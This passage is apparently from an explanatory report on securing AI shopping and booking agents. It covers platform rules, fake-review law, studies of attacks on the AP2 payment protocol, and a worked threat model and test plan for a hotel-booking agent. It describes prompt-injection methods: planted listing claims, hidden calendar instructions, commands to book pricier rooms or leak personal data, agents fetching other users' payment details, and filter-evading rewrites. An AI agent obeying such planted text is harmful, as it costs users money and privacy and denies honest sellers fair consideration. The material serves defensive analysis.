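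Heavy penalties also make a detector's false alarms more serious, and a competitor can frame a hotel by planting manipulative text in its reviews. The marketplace should therefore show the hotel the flagged passage and let it respond before a person decides whether the hotel forfeits its deposit. The marketplace can do this without revealing the detector's scoring rules, which would help future manipulators.

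### Do platforms protect the agent as a reader?

Platform rules could at least forbid sellers from manipulating agents. Davidson and colleagues looked for such rules in the listing policies of 15 platforms. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to read the policies, and two of the researchers spot-checked its findings. The table shows how many of the five platforms in each sector have each kind of rule.

| Sector | Sellers must describe their own offer truthfully | No false or denigrating claims about competitors | No manipulation of search rankings | No manipulation of AI agents |
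|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Jobs | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Holiday rentals | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rental platforms, which include Airbnb and Expedia, had the fewest protections. All five forbid C from falsely claiming to be quiet, but none has a listing rule against falsely claiming that A has closed. The survey covered listing policies, so a platform's general terms might still prohibit some of this conduct.

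Davidson and colleagues propose a new clause, "instruction integrity". It would forbid sellers to create content that steers an AI system reading the listing, either by giving it instructions or by leading it to fetch and trust material prepared elsewhere. The second prohibition covers their own invented-ingredient attack, which breaks no existing rule because the listing is visible and literally true.

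One objection is that the clause would also cover good copywriting, such as moving "rooms face a courtyard" to the top of a description because agents notice it there. The clause would be clearer if it banned only instructions addressed to AI systems and references to deceptive material the seller planted.

The clause would also be hard to enforce, as those who proposed it concede. That alone is no reason to reject it, but the clause binds only people who have an agreement with the platform. The owner of a planted web page has no such agreement, and a hotel can deny any connection to the page.

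A rule against steering agents also does little about ordinary false claims. All 15 platforms already forbid false claims, and the exaggerated descriptions in the Toolflation markets would have broken such a ban. A marketplace with limited money would probably do better to spend it on checking what sellers deliver than on writing a rule against steering.

### Fake-review law when the reader is an agent

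Unlike platform rules, existing law binds businesses that have no agreement with the platform. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews as unfair in all circumstances. It also bans businesses from saying that their reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check.

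These bans concern how a review was produced, so a fake review written to influence an agent should be as unlawful as one written for people. A hotel harmed by a competitor's lies may also have its own claim, since the US Lanham Act covers false advertising about another company's services.

General rules against deception are harder to apply to text that only an agent would read or believe. The usual test is whether a practice would mislead a reasonable or average consumer, and a consumer wouldn't see white text on a white page, for example. A court could reason that the text misled the consumer through the agent, but the wording of these rules doesn't settle the question.

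### What a payment record proves

Payment is the last step at which somebody could stop a bad choice. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a system for showing that a user authorised an agent's purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026.

AP2 uses two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised the amount. Both contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the order that the merchant signed. If anyone changes the order afterwards, the code no longer matches and the payment fails.

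If the user is present, they see the final order on a trusted screen and approve it. If the user is away, the agent signs the final order itself, and the merchant and payment companies check that it falls within limits the user signed in advance, such as a price range and a list of permitted merchants.

For the hotel request, the mandates could prove that the user authorised a payment of 140 euros to hotel C and that nobody altered the order. They would prove this even if C had lied about the noise in its listing, because the signatures cover the purchase and not the claims that led to it. In a dispute, the record might even help C show that the user had agreed to the booking.

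AP2's security document, as quoted by Louck and colleagues, calls the prevention of prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the signed limits to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's own sample agent for users who are present left those limits empty. Limits also work only for facts that software can check. "At most 150 euros" is easy to enforce, but "quiet" is not unless the order includes a noise measurement from someone other than the hotel.

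Debi and colleagues appear to have published the first attacks on AP2, in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026). One attack used planted product data to change how a shopping agent ranked products, and another made the agent reveal a different user's data. The researchers ran ten trials of one shopping task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no attack-free runs for comparison, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

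Louck and colleagues then tested three attacks on a larger scale, using the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents run on by default. In 90% of trials of the first attack, a merchant's text made the agent fetch another user's payment details. In 56% of trials of the second, the agent assembled an order that didn't match what the user had seen. The third attack, the false claim about stock or product lineage discussed earlier, succeeded to some degree on all seventeen Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies.

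Their defence, A-VIP, stops the first two attacks without blocking honest purchases. It ties each request for payment details to the user's own session and compares each item in the order with the listing the user saw. It can't detect the third attack, because an order based on a false claim still matches the listing. Instead, it asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request didn't authorise. If the user has set a budget of 150 euros, A-VIP would presumably not ask for confirmation of hotel C, because it costs 140.

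Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated attacks that cover all eight, but on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment existed. Like the other two groups, they conclude that valid signatures don't show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

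A payment system could make such lies easier to prove by recording the merchant's claims as well as the purchase. AP2 already requires the merchant to sign the order. If the order had to include the statement that C's rooms are quiet, the agent might still book C, but the user would have signed evidence of the promise. A marketplace could also hold C's deposit as security for that promise.

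## A threat model for a hotel-booking agent, worked through

Suppose a company that runs an agent on a booking site writes a threat model for the hotel request. As before, hotel A costs 120 euros, B costs 135, and C costs 140 and is noisy. The company doesn't list itself as an attacker, although a user or regulator would list the company as one.

### The task and the decision rule

Unless the company states how the agent should decide, nobody can say whether booking B instead of A was a mistake. This agent follows three steps:

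1. Drop every hotel that costs more than 150 euros or is more than ten minutes' walk from the station.
2. Drop every hotel whose guests don't confirm that it is quiet.
3. Book the cheapest hotel that remains.

Without an attack, the agent books A.

An agent without such a rule relies on its model's preferences. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, measured these preferences by asking twelve models to choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned details. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. An eco-certificate added 11.6 points, as much as a discount of about $46 a night, although only one of the three types of traveller had asked for sustainability. A hotel could therefore gain from forging a certificate unless the agent followed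 the three steps.

Agents don't always follow such rules. In the package tests by Louck and colleagues, agents often chose based on a false sentence even when the user had named the exact data fields to use.

### Inputs and what to protect

| Input | Who writes it | What the agent can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user | Trust it |
| Instructions and decision rule | The company | Trust them |
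| Calendar | The user, and anyone who sends an invitation | Read only the dates and times |
| Candidate set and its order | The site's ranking code, using signals that strangers influence | Shuffle the order |
| Price | The hotel | Compare it with the price at checkout |
| Location | The hotel | Check it on a map |
| Description and pictures | The hotel | Look for guests who confirm or contradict them |
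| Ratings and reviews | Guests, and people posing as guests | Ask the site who paid for a stay |
| Web pages | Anyone | Usually nothing |
| Payment account | The site, for registered hotels | Check it against the site's list |

The user's calendar is an easily overlooked route for attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a stranger can hide instructions in an event, and suggest giving a booking agent no access to event descriptions.

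The company wants to protect the user's money and personal data, the user's chance of getting a suitable room, and honest hotels' chance of fair consideration. Fair consideration needs its own entry because the user may barely notice the harm to a hotel. If a lie about hotel A leads the agent to book hotel B, the user pays 15 euros more, but hotel A loses the booking.

### Three attackers

The table condenses the capability tuple for each attacker.

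| Attacker | Goal | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of hotel C | Win bookings from A and B | Edit C's description, pictures, amenities and price at any time | Edit other listings or the ranking code |
| Owner of hotel B | Get the agent to reject A | Pay people to stay at A and post false reviews | Edit A's listing or see the filter's rules |
| Fraudster | Collect payments and card details | Copy the booking site and control every word of the copy | Change the real site or make search return the copy |

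C's owner may want more than a booking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe hotel listings with instructions for an agent to book a more expensive room than the user requested, or to put the user's personal data in the booking's comment field. A test that records only which hotel the agent picked would miss both.

The threat model lists the attackers separately because different defences work against them, but the tests should also include one person who combines their positions.

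### What counts as success, and what the company assumes

C's owner succeeds if the agent books C when the false text is present but another hotel when it is absent. B's owner succeeds if the agent books A when the false reviews are absent but any other hotel when they are present. The tester should separately record how many of the bookings diverted from A go to B. The fraudster succeeds if money or card details go to an account that the site has not registered for the chosen hotel, even if the agent chose the right hotel.

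Louck and colleagues distinguish four points where a tester could measure success: the model names a choice, it calls a tool with that choice, the system accepts the call, and the action takes effect. Their experiments stop at the tool call. The company also needs to know how many tool calls become bookings.

The company assumes that its payment software works and that nobody has tampered with the model or its instructions. It doesn't have to assume that users are honest if the agent has no more access to data than its user has. One of its defences, the check on who may make a claim about whom, depends on six further assumptions, which Louck and colleagues set out for software packages. For hotels, they would be:

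- The site correctly records who published each text.
- Each name refers to only one hotel.
- The model that extracts claims from the text reads them correctly.
- The site has correctly decided who may make each kind of claim.
- Every text goes through the check before the agent reads it.
- The software deletes the right sentence.

The company could easily break the fifth assumption by accident. If it later gives the agent a web browser, the agent will read pages that nobody has checked.

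### Defences and remaining risk

| Defence | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the steps, room type and comment field before the agent reads any listing | Commands to change the room or leak data | False claims about the hotels |
| Delete claims about other hotels from listings | C's lies about A | C's lies about itself |
| Accept reviews only after a paid stay | Large numbers of free fake accounts | A rival who pays for stays |
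| Require a second independent source before rejecting a hotel over a warning | A lone false warning | Several paid reviewers who agree |
| Pay only accounts on the site's list | Copied booking sites | A dishonest hotel that has registered |

C's false claim to be quiet is the hardest to stop. The decision rule requires guests to confirm the claim, but this also excludes a quiet new hotel that has no reviews yet. The company has to choose between the risk of accepting a false claim and the risk of excluding a quiet hotel. Excluding the new hotel is probably better for a user who cares a lot about noise.

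Some of the remaining risk is outside the company's control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts groups of interacting agents by how much governance they share. One organisation may govern them all, several may accept shared rules, or there may be no central authority. The same division works for the hotel agent. The company can restrict payments by itself. Only the booking site can investigate whether B's owner paid for several stays at A, or publish how often C's guests ask for refunds because of noise. Nobody governs the open web, so the company's most reliable protection there is to stop the agent from booking outside the site.

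### How many bookings could a rival divert?

Suppose B's owner posts false safety warnings about A, and the company's only defense is a text filter. Consider 1,000 requests for which the agent would book A if nobody interfered. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and each applies only to the requests that got through the previous step.

| Step | Probability | Requests remaining | Defence that lowers the probability |
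|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves the false reviews | 0.40 | 400 | Accept reviews only after a paid stay |
| The reviews pass the filter | 0.78 | 312 | Compare accounts as well as wording |
| The reviews change the choice from A to B | 0.60 | 187 | Require a second source |
| The booking goes through | 0.90 | 168 | Ask the user before paying |

P(diverted) = 0.40 × 0.78 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.168

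B's owner therefore gains about 168 bookings. The 0.78 and 0.60 are close to the rates that Zendel and colleagues measured for false safety warnings in other travel services, while the 0.40 and 0.90 are invented for the example. Some requests may also move from A to other hotels, so A could lose more bookings than B gains.

If B earns 30 euros from each diverted booking, the attack brings in 5,040 euros. Suppose the attack takes four false reviews, each requiring a paid stay at A. The four stays cost 480 euros, which B recovers after 16 diverted bookings, or about 95 requests.

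Halving any of the four probabilities cuts the number of diverted bookings to 84, so the company should start with whichever is cheapest to reduce. In Zendel and colleagues' tests, requiring a second source cut attack success to about a twentieth of its previous rate. The same reduction here would leave about 9 diverted bookings, worth 270 euros, which is less than the reviews cost. But the reviews stay on the site, and the diverted bookings would cover that cost after about 1,800 requests, so the site still has to find and remove them.

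The other two attackers have different costs. C's owner can edit a description for free, so only the risk of losing a deposit or the account deters lying. The fraudster pays for a website but keeps the full 120 euros from each diverted payment, four times what B earns per booking, so the attack may be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds.

### When the probabilities depend on one another

The multiplication is correct only if the tester measures each probability on the cases that survived the previous step. If the tester measures the rates separately, their product can be very wrong.

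Wording that passes a filter may be less persuasive. When an adaptive attacker wrote 30 templates to evade Louck and colleagues' check, 27 passed it every time. The original false sentences had won 59 of 72 decisions on the same agent. Multiplying these two rates gives a predicted success rate of about 74%, but the templates changed only 1.7% of decisions because most of them were too vague to persuade the agent.

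Retrieval can also affect how often false reviews persuade the agent. In one of Zendel and colleagues' tests, a keyword search found false reviews for 59% of requests, and the attack worked 98% of the time when the agent received the reviews directly. The measured success rate was 30%, about half the 58% that multiplying those two rates would predict.

Even the correct conditional rate can give the wrong answer if it is an average over different services. In that test, the agent chose the attacker's company in 61.8% of cases where the search returned a page with false reviews. Multiplying this by 59% gives 36%, still above the measured 30%. Both rates are averages over taxi drivers and jeep tours, so the search must have found the false reviews more often for the service where they were less persuasive. The company should therefore multiply the rates separately for each city or type of request,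 then average the results.

One defence can also change two probabilities. If the filter removes three of four false reviews, the remaining one is less likely to satisfy a rule that requires a second source. Testing the defences together is the only way to measure their combined effect.

### The test plan

The company prepares 360 requests that differ in wording, city, dates and hotel names, because repeating the same request adds little information. When Baig and colleagues ran 108 choices five times each, eight of the eleven models they tested picked the same hotel every time.

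Three hotels can appear in six orders, so the company uses each order for 60 requests. In Baig and colleagues' study, being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash it raised a hotel's chance of selection by about 26 percentage points. Asking the agent for its reasons wouldn't have revealed this, because the models mentioned position in at most 0.7% of their explanations.

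The company runs each request with every version in the table, keeping the hotels, their order and the model version the same.

| Version | What the reviews or listings contain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Genuine material only | How often the agent books each hotel anyway |
| Attack | A false warning about A, or C's false claim to be quiet | Whether the lie changes the booking |
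| Honest persuasion | A well-written, true description of a hotel's advantages | Whether the defences penalise ordinary selling |
| True warning | A real hazard at A that independent guests report | Whether the agent still responds to danger |
| Adaptive attack | A lie rewritten to evade the defences | Whether the defences still work once attackers know them |

Every version should have the same number of added reviews, in the same place, as in Zendel and colleagues' control tests. Otherwise, a difference between versions might come from the amount of text rather than its content.

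The adaptive attacker knows the filter and the rule about second sources, has money for ten stays, and can revise its text after practice runs. The company then tests the final text on new requests. It counts an attack as successful only if the text passes the defences and changes the booking. For the fraudster, the company does separate runs in which it adds a copied site to the search results and records where the payment goes.

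The company also runs the versions without an attack, both with the defences on and with them off. The share of bookings that differ is how often the defences disturb honest choices. Someone should read the changed cases, because a defence may occasionally improve a choice. The company should set its pass marks before the first run, for example that an attack changes fewer than 1% of choices and the defences disturb fewer than 1% of honest ones. Baig and colleagues published a digital fingerprint of their design so others can check that they did not change it after seeing the results.

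### Why zero successes doesn't mean zero risk

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 4%. Each trial then has a 96% chance of failure, and the chance that 72 independent trials all fail is 0.96⁷², or about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 72 trials therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 4%. In general, the highest rate still compatible with zero successes in *n* trials, at 95% confidence, is:

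*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

This gives 4.1% for 72 trials and 0.8% for 360. If the trials place the false reviews directly in front of the agent, these rates replace the 0.60 in the chain. B's owner could still divert up to 11 bookings per 1,000 requests after 72 clean trials, or 2 after 360. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand, which may be enough for the fraudster, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

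Louck and colleagues give an upper limit of 5.1% on how often GPT-5.5 would choose the attacker's package, which it never did in 72 tool calls. Their limit is higher because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one. The 72 calls also covered only 24 pairs of packages. If the three calls for each pair always gave the same result, there would effectively be 24 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 12%.

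The same caution applies to side effects. Louck and colleagues' recommended defence disturbed none of 348 honest choices, but the true rate of disturbance could still be as high as about 0.9%.

### When the agent should ask the user

Asking before every booking sounds safe, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The agent should therefore ask only when a question is worth the interruption:

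chance of a wrong booking × unrecoverable loss × share of that loss the question would prevent > cost of interrupting the user

Suppose the user would pay 2 euros to avoid an interruption. If there is good evidence that both A and B are quiet, choosing the wrong one costs the user 15 euros. With a 10% chance of error, asking would save at most 1.50 euros on average, so the agent should book A without asking.

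Now suppose A and B are full, C's booking is non-refundable, and the only evidence that C is quiet is its own listing. No hotel satisfies the decision rule, so the agent has to ask the user before making an exception. If there is a 20% chance that C is noisy, and a noisy room is worthless to the user, the expected loss from booking it is 28 euros. The user doesn't know whether C is noisy either, but can decide whether to take the risk or raise the budget. Asking is worthwhile even if it prevents only a tenth of that loss.

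Free cancellation makes a booking reversible only if the user discovers the mistake before the deadline. It helps with a wrong date, which the user can see in the confirmation, but not with noise that the user first hears during the stay.

A warning that A has closed is harder to handle. If the warning is false, switching to B costs the user 15 euros. If it is true and A gives no refund, ignoring it costs 185 euros, because the user loses A's price of 120 and the 65 euros of benefit from staying at B. The user is better off switching if the chance that the warning is true exceeds:

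price difference ÷ value of a suitable room = 15 ÷ 200 = 7.5%

With a guaranteed refund, the threshold rises to about 19%. With no refund and B priced at 149 euros instead of 135, it is 14.5%. The closer the prices, the less doubt an attacker has to create. An agent that considers only the user's interests may therefore be right to reject A because of a weak warning, and most of the harm falls on A. Requiring a second source protects A, but may cost the user more when the warning is true.

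Asking the user can't establish whether A is open, so the agent should first check with the hotel or the site. If neither can confirm in time that A is open, the agent should tell the user about the warning and ask whether saving 15 euros is worth the risk.

These considerations lead to four rules:

- If the payment account is not on the site's list, refuse to pay. Don't ask, because the copied site may convince the user too.
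- If removing one unverified claim would change the booking, try to check the claim.
- If the agent can't check it and the expected loss justifies an interruption, ask the user and identify the claim.
- Otherwise, book and mention any unverified claim in the confirmation.

An attacker could post many warnings to make the agent ask users so many questions that they stop reading them. So the test should also record how many questions the agent asks per 1,000 requests, with and without an attack.

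### Changes for a recruiter ranking applicants

For a recruiter, the options are applicants who write their own résumés, and the company must protect fair consideration for the other applicants as well as the employer's choice. An applicant usually can't read rival résumés, so an attack would replace the warning about a named rival with a general instruction, such as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of telling the agent to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. The threat of a copied site no longer applies, but someone might apply under a false identity. An attack succeeds if it gets the applicant onto the shortlist, so the tester measures the top-k rate and records who drops out. If the agent reads every résumé, the retrieval probability becomes 1, and the last step becomes an invitation to interview. Price no longer helps decide when to ask, but reversibility matters more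 because a rejected applicant may never learn of the mistake, so a person should review close decisions and any rejection that depends on an unverified claim before the employer sends it.
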